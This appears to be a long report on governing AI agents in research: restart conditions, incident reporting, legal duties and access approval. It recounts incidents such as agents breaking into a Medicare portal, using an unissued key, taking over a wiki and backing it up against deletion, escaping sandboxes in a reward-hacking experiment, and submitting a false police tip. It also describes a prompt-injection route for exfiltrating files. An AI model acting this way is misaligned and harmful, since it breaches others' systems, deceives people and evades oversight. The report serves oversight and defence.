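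### What has to be true before a restart

Anthropic's longest reported freeze began in April 2026, before the summer's incidents, and lasted roughly a month. It covered all changes to the environments used in the company's main training runs, but not the training itself. Anthropic had been creating training environments faster than its systems could check them, and had found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which may teach a model to hide its reasoning.

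During that month, Anthropic rebuilt the software and the review process. Every environment must now follow an agreed specification. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks, misconfiguration and opportunities to cheat. Each repaired environment had to pass a new certification before returning to training.

Anthropic has some experimental evidence that this matters. It trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. The experiment exaggerates the effect of leaving in a few flawed environments, because it used only flawed ones, which would be a minority in normal training. Anthropic also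 doesn't think that cheating in training fully explains the behavior.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sets a different kind of condition by requiring testers to justify internet access each time. On 1 October, it published an update on its security changes and the remaining work.

Anthropic requires each environment to pass certification once before it returns to use, while AISI requires one kind of access to be justified for every test. A certificate goes out of date if someone changes a setting, which is why Anthropic also wants testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation. A repeated justification stays current, but it relies on people who want the access to judge whether they need it, and they could all start giving the same routine answers. It makes sense for a research group to certify each new environment and recheck the riskiest permissions before each run.

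None of these organisations waited for a full explanation before restarting. Anthropic resumed its cyber evaluations while it was still investigating why its models had acted as they did. AISI published its examination of Mythos 5's behaviour on 23 October, three weeks after its security update. There is a reasonable case for this, because a closed network contains an agent whatever caused its behaviour, and investigators need to run the model to study it.

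A team may fix the vulnerability it knows about and restart an agent that is still looking for others, as OpenAI did with its package service in July. A team that can't explain an agent's behaviour should therefore wait to restart it until there is a safeguard that doesn't depend on the repaired part.

The three agencies' conditions for restarting are stricter than most teams will be used to. The operator should rebuild from verified versions and fix or report the flaws that the agent exploited. It should confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits, permissions and shutdown mechanism all work, and show that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. It should record the decision and the remaining risk, and restart only if senior leaders are satisfied with that risk.

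Most of this also works on a small scale. If the laboratory's agent has overwritten another group's rows, a colleague can restore the table, replace the agent's token with one that covers only the right rows, and use the new token to attempt the same edit on a copy of the table. If the service refuses the edit, the colleague can start a harmless task and check that stopping it works. These steps might take an afternoon.

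A research team can restore an agent's access in stages. Anthropic resumed most of its reinforcement learning after several weeks but kept some high-risk environments paused until staff could review them by hand, and others until it had a better classifier. The laboratory could let its agent read the table again on the first day and propose changes a week later, once a colleague has compared the agent's work with the raw data.

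## Reporting incidents inside and outside the project

If a laboratory's AI agent overwrites another group's rows of data, that group should hear what happened before the agent is restarted, and ideally before wrong figures appear in the group's paper. This depends on whether someone who notices the problem recognises that it should be reported and knows whom to tell.

### What counts as an incident

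Some definitions of an incident require actual harm. OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI events, uses "hazard" for a credible risk that hasn't yet hurt anyone and "incident" only for actual harm. This distinction works for statistics compiled afterwards, but it works badly for a research team because the person making the first report usually doesn't yet know whether there was any harm.

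A team can usually tell much sooner whether somebody had authorised what the agent did. For a research project, a workable definition is that an incident is any event in which an agent:

- acts, or tries to act, outside its scope, for whatever reason;
- affects people, data or systems outside the project in a way that nobody meant to allow; or
- works while a control that should contain or watch it is missing or broken.

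The first condition includes blocked attempts and prompt injection, and the second includes unintended actions that did no harm. The third covers a firewall that somebody left open, even if the agent never detected it. If the agent enters milligrams as grams in its own table and a colleague catches it in review, that is an ordinary error and doesn't need an incident report.

Three cases from Australia are borderline incidents. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) describes the actions of OpenAI's agents at several public bodies during training and evaluation. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, they tried to bypass access controls and failed, and the material they did download appears to have been public. A definition based on harm would exclude this attempt. But according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026),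 an agent that had failed to get non-public data from the institute then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An alarm on the failed attempt might have ended the run before the break-in, which is a good reason to count blocked attempts as incidents.

At the Victorian Department of Health, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve settings and aggregate survey statistics. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this should have been accessible. The event still meets the definition of an incident, because nobody had given the agents that key. The department needs to know about it because only the department can say whether the data was meant to be open.

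The third case didn't involve an AI laboratory. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), discusses press reports of an assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo this. Although the user got the booking, this counts as an incident rather than just a bug because the other customer lost their place without anyone having approved it.

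Counting blocked attempts creates work. An agent that makes 300 calls a day may be refused several times for routine reasons, such as trying to download from an unlisted site, and people would soon stop writing reports if each refusal needed one. Software can count the refusals the agent accepts, and a person can review them once a week. Someone should file a report the same day if the agent tries another route, uses a credential nobody gave it, or touches something that belongs to an outsider.

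### A model fault or a security matter

OpenAI handled two events of 2026 differently. SiliconANGLE reports that the Hugging Face break-in received a conventional security response and that OpenAI disclosed it the next day. In the spring, OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and used it as a message board, which OpenAI regarded as a kind of misalignment it had already described in its research. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that officials knew about the wiki and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI said it wasn't a security incident.

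An incident can be both "misalignment" and a "security incident", because the first term describes a cause and the second an effect. Problems arise when the label determines who gets the report. Researchers who study model behaviour tend to collect examples and publish them together. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI admits that it often waited until it had several cases for one report or put them in the documentation for a new model. One case from October 2025, in which a model uploaded a file to the internet in order to cite it, became public only in September 2026. A security team would normally begin by containing the problem, saving the logs and contacting anyone affected. On the wiki, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026), a moderator was deleting the agents' pages while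 an agent made backups.

The opposite mistake is to treat an event only as a security matter. The security team fixes the vulnerability, but nobody asks why the agent was looking for one. This is roughly what happened with OpenAI's package service in July. A report form can help avoid both mistakes by having separate questions about who or what was affected and why the event happened. People should decide how quickly to act based on the answer to the first question.

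OpenAI published a new reporting framework on 16 September. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, any employee can flag a case, and investigators place it on one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. The third track, for complex cases, has no fixed timetable, and only this track includes possible notice to outsiders. It's reasonable to publish complex cases later, but notice to the affected organisation needs its own deadline so that it doesn't have to wait for the public report.

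### The path inside a project

Suppose a student in the laboratory notices that the agent has copied a partner's unpublished readings into a shared table. The project's lead is travelling and has a paper due on Friday. A written path could look like this:

1. The student tells the project's incident contact at once and may stop the agent without asking anyone. The contact should be neither the lead nor the person who ran the agent, and needs a deputy.
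2. The contact opens a record with the time of each event and separates what people know from what they suspect.
3. A system administrator who didn't run the agent preserves the evidence, out of reach of the project team as well as the agent.
4. The contact checks who outside the project needs to know and which deadlines have started.
5. If the lead disagrees or doesn't answer within a day, the contact goes to the institution's security team, data protection officer or research integrity office. The lead can add information but can't close the report alone.
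6. The contact tells the student what the team decided and why.

The fifth step matters because the lead has the most to lose if the project is delayed. Requiring a second person to close a report also guards against honest misjudgement, as when staff at OpenAI and Anthropic dismissed warnings.

People also need to feel safe reporting their own mistakes. OpenAI's policy for staff who raise concerns lists improper system access, bypassing access controls and unauthorised communication channels as examples of misconduct. Those phrases would describe much of what OpenAI's agents did in 2026, so a researcher who had started such an agent might wonder whether reporting it would count as admitting misconduct. A project can reduce this fear by stating in writing that it won't punish anyone for promptly reporting an agent's behaviour, even if their own settings caused it, except in cases of deliberate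 misuse or concealment.

Anonymity offers less protection in a small group, where only three people may have had access to the agent. A doctoral student also depends on the project lead for references and perhaps a salary, so the student needs a reporting channel outside the department, run by someone with no stake in the project, and a way to challenge later decisions that look like reprisal. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, protects certain safety staff at developers when they report catastrophic dangers and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, but it does not protect students in ordinary laboratories.

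### Who outside the project needs to know

| Recipient | When to tell them | What they need first |
|---|---|---|
| Affected party | As soon as the team thinks its agent reached their data, systems or staff | Times, accounts and addresses used, and anything the agent changed |
| Data custodian | After any use or copying outside the approval | Which data, where copies may be and who could open them |
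| Funder | When the grant's terms require it, or the event affects results or participants | The effect on the project and what the team has paused |
| Model provider | When the model got around a limit, or the provider received data it shouldn't have | Model version, times and request numbers, without the private data |
| Regulator | When a law requires it | The known facts, the open questions and the date of the next update |

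Contracts can set tighter deadlines than laws. For example, NIH's agreement for controlled genomic data requires a team to notify the committee that approved its access within 24 hours of identifying a data incident.

It also helps to find the right address before an incident happens. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach to a mailbox where members of the public send security tips. According to Information Age's timeline, which is based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the message arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September and staff first saw it in a daily check almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the country's cyber security coordinators learned of the breach nine days after the email. Anyone sending an urgent report should also telephone, and keep trying until a person confirms that they have it.

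### Two timelines and more than 100 notices

The Medicare breach took place on 18 June US time, early on 19 June in Australia. A model that OpenAI never meant to release was researching public spending on medicines. OpenAI apologises in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for its models' unauthorised access to government websites and for its response. It says the model ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files, but did not access individual patient records.

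Anthropic's case was smaller. Its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a form about an unsolved murder on a Philadelphia police website. It falsely claimed to remember seeing someone who matched a description. The instructions banned logins, purchases and personal data but "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic said the incident had minimal real-world impact. That appears to be true, but only because the police website's filter treated the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators.

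| | Medicare portal | False police tip |
|---|---|---|
| First action | 19 June, Australian time | 18 July |
| Developer finds it | By 12 August, 54 days later | 28 September, 72 days later |
| Affected body receives notice | 10 September, after another 29 days | 7 October, after another 9 days |
| Total delay | 83 days | 81 days |
| Public disclosure | 24 September, by the Australian government | 9 October, by Anthropic and the police |

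Neither the Australian government nor the Philadelphia police had discovered the problem on their own. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said an investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the false homicide tip "unacceptable" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, 2026).

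Most of the delay in both cases came before the developer knew about the event. If each company had sent notice within three days of finding the event, the total delays would still have been 57 and 75 days. If they had found the events on the day they happened and taken just as long to decide to send notice, the delays would have been 29 and 9 days. Better detection would have saved more time than a stricter deadline for notice, although OpenAI's 29 days are hard to defend when another organisation had a weakness to repair.

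The Medicare case came out of a much larger search. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September. OpenAI sends a notice if a model bypassed an organisation's security controls without authorisation or affected the availability of its services. It leans towards sending one in doubtful cases, including when it can't tell whether data was meant to be public. OpenAI warns that a notice doesn't mean that a system was compromised or that anyone's private information was accessed, so the figure shouldn't be read as a count of break-ins.

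OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of records with some 7,000 processors, at a cost of more than half a million dollars a day. AI systems narrowed down the cases before people investigated them. After a month, the company hadn't found another compromise on the scale of the one at Hugging Face, but it expected to send more notices. Outsiders had already found some of the activity. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that new data linked the agents to a dozen more websites.

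A small team can avoid most of this expense by keeping a short index, separate from the full logs, that lists every outside address its agents contact, the time, and the credential used. If a university asks whether one of the team's agents accessed its server in June, someone can then answer in a few minutes.

### What the law requires

The main reporting duties cover either powerful models or personal data.

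| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; catastrophic harm; or a model deceiving its developer to defeat controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
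| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of the most powerful models | Much the same events, after amendments that brought the act closer to California's | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Serious incidents, including death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights | Without undue delay. A voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the event |
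| EU and UK data protection law | The organisation that controls the personal data | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware. People at high risk must also hear without undue delay |
| HIPAA, the US health privacy law | Health providers, insurers and their contractors | A breach of unsecured health information | Notice to patients without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovery |

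In California, "catastrophic" means that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The clause on deception is the exception, because it doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. But it excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, and the developer has to judge whether the event shows that the risk of catastrophe has risen.

The EU code, which OpenAI has signed, sets reporting deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents doesn't fit neatly under either security breaches or serious harm. The AI Act also excludes research and testing on a model before it reaches the market, except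 for testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers could disagree about whether a training run that accidentally reaches a live website is excluded research or real-world testing.

On the published facts, the Medicare breach probably triggered none of the five duties, since nobody was injured and OpenAI found no access to patient records. The police tip falls outside them more clearly, because the model sent false information and took nothing. Most incidents in scientific projects would also fall outside them. A biology group that uses a hosted model isn't a frontier developer, and no law in the table requires it to report an agent that overwrites a neighbour's measurements, publishes a partner's chemical data or makes 40 failed attempts to open a locked folder. Contracts, funding terms and the institution's own rules have to cover such cases, so a project needs a broader definition of an incident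 than the legal ones.

According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI is working on proposed ways to report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government. Information Age says that the Medicare breach gave Australia's government more reason to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His office alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The office calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" given the environment OpenAI chose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

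IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, one under the state's unfair competition law and one for public nuisance. Both kinds of claim long predate SB 53. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks. The state wants court-ordered changes, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If a court counted 80 events as one violation each, each defendant would owe only $200,000, so the other remedies probably matter more to OpenAI.

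OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he points to OpenAI's technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and reporting framework, and says the company will keep working with the attorney general's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

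The suit could make other organisations more reluctant to keep full records, since the state is using OpenAI's own count against it. But an organisation that doesn't count its incidents can't warn anyone about them, and its silence would look worse if an outsider found them first. A law could make organisations less reluctant by giving them some credit for prompt notice without excusing the original failure.

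### Early notice with incomplete facts

There are good reasons to wait before disclosing an incident. Early accounts are often wrong, and a public report may lead attackers to an unrepaired weakness. Metz, Stone and Bleiberg report in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was balancing transparency against the time needed to search its logs and work with affected organisations. He also conceded that the company hadn't moved as fast as it would have liked.

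The Medicare notice shows that waiting doesn't guarantee accuracy. In an email on 10 September, four weeks after recording the incident, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. But its 28 September statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The agency needed to know this quickly because it could replace the credentials only after learning they were exposed.

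OpenAI published its first account of the Hugging Face incident while its review was still running. By 30 July it had added that the agents also used accounts on four other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes are a failure of public reporting only if they are made silently. A dated correction lets readers see what an organisation knew at each point. Dubach's view seems right, provided that the organisation sends the correction to everyone who received the first version and doesn't just edit a web page.

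The risk of exposing a weakness comes mostly from public disclosure. A private notice goes to the people who can fix the problem, so it should come first and contain the technical details. The public account can leave those out until the repair is complete. Fortune reported that a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University had recorded the agents' queries along with one user's access key. Publicising that page before the university removed the key would have given readers access to it.

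Affected organisations may also want time to prepare. Information Age found that Australian government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. A short agreed delay is reasonable, but it needs an end date, because either side may prefer never to publish. OpenAI's policy on weaknesses it finds in other people's software sets no strict timetable. The policy allows OpenAI to publish with the supplier's permission, when there is credible evidence that someone is exploiting the weakness, or when the public interest requires it. If OpenAI's own agent has already used the weakness, the second condition is arguably met from the start.

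In its first message to the partner, the laboratory could write, "The agent copied your readings into a shared table at about 2 pm on Tuesday. We have closed the table and saved its access log. We don't yet know whether anyone outside the group opened it. We will write again by noon tomorrow." If the log later shows that a visitor downloaded the table, the partner will already be expecting the second message and may have started preparing a patent application.

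## Who approves access, and what approval can check

After a message like that, the partner will probably ask who let the agent open its readings. The answer may be several people, none of whom approved what happened. The project lead had agreed to a study, an administrator had given the agent's account access to a folder, and a student had clicked "yes" when the agent asked to update a table.

### Projects, standing permissions and single actions

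Someone who approves a research project usually relies on a written description, and the approval often lasts a year or more. They can judge the question and the methods but see none of the agent's steps. A standing permission lets the agent repeatedly do one kind of thing, such as reading a folder, without asking. Its approver can inspect and test the settings but has to guess the situations in which the agent will use the permission. Someone who approves a single action sees the actual request, but often for only a few seconds and without the steps that led to it.

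Approval at one level doesn't replace approval at the others. For example, an ethics board that approves a study of hospital readmissions hasn't checked the firewall, and a researcher who lets an agent send one file hasn't agreed to let it send the next.

Standing permissions probably deserve the most suspicion, because people grant them once and then stop thinking of them as decisions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the internet access behind its July incident as standard in its cyber testing and common among evaluators of advanced models, so its testers had followed the rules. An expiry date, or a rule that the permission lapses with each new generation of models, would have forced someone to review it as models improved.

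### What each approver can judge

| Approver | Can judge | Needs others to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Project lead | Whether the task needs the access, and whether the results make sense | Risks to people outside the project |
| Data custodian | Whether the use fits the participants' consent and the terms of the data | Whether the agent's settings work |
| Security team | What the agent's accounts can reach, and whether the limits and stops work | Whether the research is worth the risk |
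| Ethics board | Whether the study treats participants acceptably, including anyone the agent might contact | Software, and whatever changes after the board has met |
| Safety reviewers | How the model behaves when it is stuck or tempted, and how much harm it could do | Local data, contracts and equipment |

Most scientific projects have no safety reviewers of their own. They can use the developer's published tests, but those tests used other tasks and settings.

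The security team should test the environment as well as read its description. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite the institute's first countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A reviewer would probably not have predicted this from a diagram of the sandbox.

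Approvers can also want incompatible things. Anthropic found that companies' security teams disliked that the isolated machine used to contain the agent in Claude Cowork also blocked their monitoring software. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but these don't allow live monitoring. A custodian might gladly accept this arrangement for patient records while the security team objects, and both positions would be reasonable. They need to settle the disagreement before the first run.

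The project lead has to be one of the approvers, since nobody else knows as well what the task requires. She shouldn't be the only one. Suppose access is worth *B* to her and carries a probability *p* of harm *H*, of which she would bear a share *s*. Approving it pays for her whenever

*B* > *spH*

but it is worthwhile for everyone together only if *B* > *pH*. If she would bear a tenth of the harm, she gains by approving access whose expected harm is up to ten times its benefit. She needn't be dishonest for this to matter, because people who want a result find it easy to believe that the risk is small.

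A custodian who would be blamed for a leak but gets no credit for a better treatment has the opposite bias, a reason to refuse almost everything. Adding a second approver therefore makes the decision safer but not necessarily better. Setting a deadline for an answer helps, as does asking anyone who refuses to name the change that would make the request acceptable. If the two approvers still disagree, someone senior who gains little either way can decide.

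### How AI developers and AISI review access

At OpenAI, the main review concerns the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets up a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company, which recommends the safeguards a powerful model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI has since published a second document on its legal duties but says the 2025 framework remains the foundation.

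OpenAI's framework sets when safeguards are required according to a model's capabilities. A model with "High" capability in a tracked area, such as cybersecurity, needs safeguards before release. If the model has High cybersecurity capability, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company, because a model that could get past sandboxes and monitors might undermine control of every other risk. A model with "Critical" capability needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate.

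Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold that month and tested its safeguards on smaller runs first. A research team with 50,000 records can work in the same order by letting an agent analyse 1,000 of them and examining what it did before deciding about the rest.

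The framework is less useful as a template for ordinary access decisions. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Leaking a patient database would fall far below that threshold, so a model can pass this review and still be a bad choice for a particular dataset.

The review also leaves the decision with executives who are responsible for both the company's growth and its safety, so they face the project lead's problem on a larger scale. The voluntary White House accord that OpenAI and five other companies signed on 29 September 2026 is meant to make oversight more independent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that hears from all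 of these and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

A committee can only oversee what it has the staff and information to examine. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) sees early signs that OpenAI's nonprofit, which is supposed to oversee the company, may lack the staff and access to do so. The group concedes that much of the relevant information isn't public, so its suspicion is unconfirmed.

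The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic make decisions closer to those a research team faces. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access each time, and CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* adds that AISI is understood to be introducing real-time monitoring and revising its evaluation methods. On 12 October, AISI also published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which gives its view of which technical practices developers most urgently need and how it will work with industry to develop them, so it is closer to a plan than a finished standard.

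Anthropic considers tests that need the internet case by case and requires that testers be able to detect and halt a stray run. Any approver could usefully ask whether testers can do this, rather than whether the test is safe, which would only get an opinion. Someone can check the answer by starting a harmless run that breaks a rule on purpose and timing how long it takes to stop.

In their October guide, the three US agencies ask that senior leaders be satisfied with the risk before a first run and before a restart. According to National Law Review, a structured risk assessment should come first. The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies also want people and AI systems to attack the controls before anyone relies on them, but want AI systems to take part only where a stray action couldn't harm critical systems. Requiring leaders to be "satisfied" is a weak condition unless they write down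 in advance what would satisfy them.

### What OpenAI's outside assessors may see

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that each assessor gets what its evaluation requires. This can include checkpoints of unfinished models, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and conversations with the researchers responsible.

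METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish what it finds. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice.

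Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how much the details of an access agreement matter. The blogger thezvi quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

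This is more access than many outside testers have had. OpenAI says that in earlier work, groups testing for cyber and biological risks tried models with and without safety mitigations, and several other organisations could read the models' chain of thought. But thezvi points out that Sam Altman had promised assessors the same access as an employee, and that access chosen to suit each evaluation falls short of that. An employee can come across things that nobody would think to show an assessor.

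The assessors can look, test and publish, but neither account describes a power to stop a training run or block a release. A veto would make six people with a four-month view of OpenAI responsible for decisions they could see only in part, and it would give the company a strong reason to show them less. Publication gives the assessors some influence, especially when they can report that OpenAI wouldn't confirm something, but it works slowly, and an agent can do damage within an afternoon.

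For a research project, it seems best to let an outside reviewer pause an agent until someone senior replies in writing, but leave the institution to decide whether the agent continues.

### Whether human approval makes an action safe

Most agent products ask a person to confirm risky steps, on the theory that a person would refuse a harmful one. Written out, the argument runs:

1. The action waits until a person has answered.
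2. The request describes what the action will do.
3. The person understands the description well enough to recognise harm.
4. The person is paying attention and is free to refuse.
5. Therefore the person refuses harmful actions, and the ones that go ahead are safe.

Software that is meant to wait for a user's approval can sometimes act before getting it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that involved code running before the user had agreed to anything, so the user's judgement made no difference. In the simplest case, a downloaded project's settings could take effect before the user had answered whether to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed this by changing Claude Code to read such settings only after the user had accepted.

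An accurate description of a permission can leave out its risks. Claude Cowork had standing permission to connect to Anthropic's own service, which it needs to work. A person asked to approve "connect to Anthropic" would reasonably have said yes. But outsiders showed Anthropic that someone could use hidden instructions in a file to send a user's documents through this connection to a stranger's account. Anthropic has since narrowed the permission to requests that belong to the user's own session.

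Whether an approver understands a request depends on the person and on the kind of request. Anthropic thought per-step approval was workable for Claude Code because its typical user is a programmer who can read the commands. It doesn't expect an office worker to judge a line of code that deletes files, so for Cowork it relies on a fixed boundary. A biologist may be the only person who can tell whether a normalisation step is sound and still have no idea what a network command does, so different requests from one agent should go to different people.

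A student whose supervisor is waiting for a figure has little freedom to refuse an AI system's access request. Software can make this worse by offering only "yes" and "cancel the task".

Approval doesn't guarantee a safe result, because a person can approve ten harmless steps that add up to a harmful result, or share the agent's mistake about the facts. In Anthropic's February exercise, the employee who had been tricked into starting the task would presumably have approved its steps too. Approval establishes who is answerable for an action and gives a competent person a chance to object. That chance is most useful when the person knows something the software can't, such as which tube is actually on the bench.

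### Why a 93% approval rate doesn't show carelessness

Anthropic's figure that users approved about 93% of permission prompts is, by itself, weak evidence that people click without reading, though it is often cited as proof. Judging that would also require knowing how many requests deserved refusal and which ones people refused.

Suppose two users each receive 2,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The careful user refuses all 100, along with 40 harmless requests that look suspicious to her. The careless user refuses 7% of requests at random, which comes to 7 harmful ones and 133 harmless ones. Both have approved 93% of their requests, but the careless user has approved 93 harmful ones and the careful user none.

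In symbols, if a share *h* of requests is harmful and a person approves harmful requests at rate *a* and harmless ones at rate *b*, then

approval rate = *ha* + (1 − *h*)*b*

The approval rate alone can't be used to work out both *a* and *b*, and only *a* measures protection. If agents mostly make reasonable requests, as they usually seem to, even a perfect supervisor would approve most of them.

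Elsewhere in its account, Anthropic gives better evidence of fatigue, reporting that it appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. The company's usage data show that experienced users approve automatically about twice as often as new ones, but interrupt the agent more often while it works. They may be supervising better by watching the whole task and stepping in when it drifts. Anthropic warns that drift gets harder to notice as agents write more ambitious programs, and harder still with several agents running at once.

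A team can measure its own *a* by occasionally inserting a fake request that should be refused, such as one to send a dummy patient file to an outside address. Everyone should know that these tests will happen, but not when. If a reviewer approves three fakes out of ten, the team has a problem that the overall approval rate would not have shown. Giving the reviewer fewer requests would probably help more than a reprimand.

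### Rules that users write and choices that software predicts

People who tire of constant approval requests could set rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent took 18 actions, 7 of them beyond what the user had asked for. In one condition, people approved actions individually. In another, a model reviewed the actions for them. In the third, a language model sorted the actions into four categories by consequence, and people wrote a policy by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category. Before the simulated day, everyone judged two examples from every category, so the people writing policies had some idea of what their rules would cover.

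The people with policies approved the largest share of the seven overreaching actions. Many actions outside the original request went ahead after users approved them.

This result is surprising for a method meant to give people more control. A likely explanation is that the categories leave out the task, which determines whether an action is overreach. Sending a file might be what the user wanted in one task and a serious breach in another, but its consequence belongs to the same category in both, so a rule that allows file sharing would allow both. People who had already written rules may also have trusted the system more and read its questions less closely.

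The study was small, with about 38 people per condition if its 113 participants were divided evenly, and its simulated day put no real money or data at risk. Still, it undermines the assumption that a rule is safer because the user wrote it. A research team has some advantage over these participants because it can write rules that mention the task ("may save to this branch until Friday") as well as the consequence.

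Zhou and Zhang describe systems that learn a person's preferences about sharing data in different contexts, so that the agent doesn't have to ask each time. For example, someone might always let an assistant show her calendar to colleagues but never to a shop, and a few earlier answers could be enough to predict her next one.

A program that always answered "yes" would have matched Anthropic's users about 93% of the time, so high accuracy means little for predictors of this kind unless they also catch most of the refusals. If a predictor learned from answers people gave when tired, it will reproduce those answers. Research data raises a further problem because the program predicts only what the user wants, and a researcher's willingness to share a patient's record does not mean the patient has consented.

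### The case for automated approval

The best argument for automating approval is that nobody will check every tool call properly for long. If an agent makes 300 calls a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, a person would need two and a half hours to check them all. If software settles all but 10 of the calls, the person needs only five minutes and has some chance of checking those 10 properly.

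Software also doesn't have to be very good to outperform a distracted reviewer. Claude Code's auto mode misses about 17% of overeager actions, so it does better than any reviewer who would approve more than 17% of them. The careless user above approved 93%. A rested expert with few requests might approve almost none, and replacing her with auto mode would make review worse. Most teams have never measured their reviewers, so they don't know whether auto mode would do better.

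In Janus, one of the systems that Zhou and Zhang review, standing rules settle the requests they cover, and the rest go to a permission assistant that can consult the user. Another system, Conseca, derives its restrictions from information that someone has marked as trusted, which makes it harder for a malicious web page to influence them. Zhou and Zhang caution that such systems are correct only if the translation from ordinary language preserves the intended restriction. For example, "Don't share patient data" might become a rule that covers one folder but misses the copies in another.

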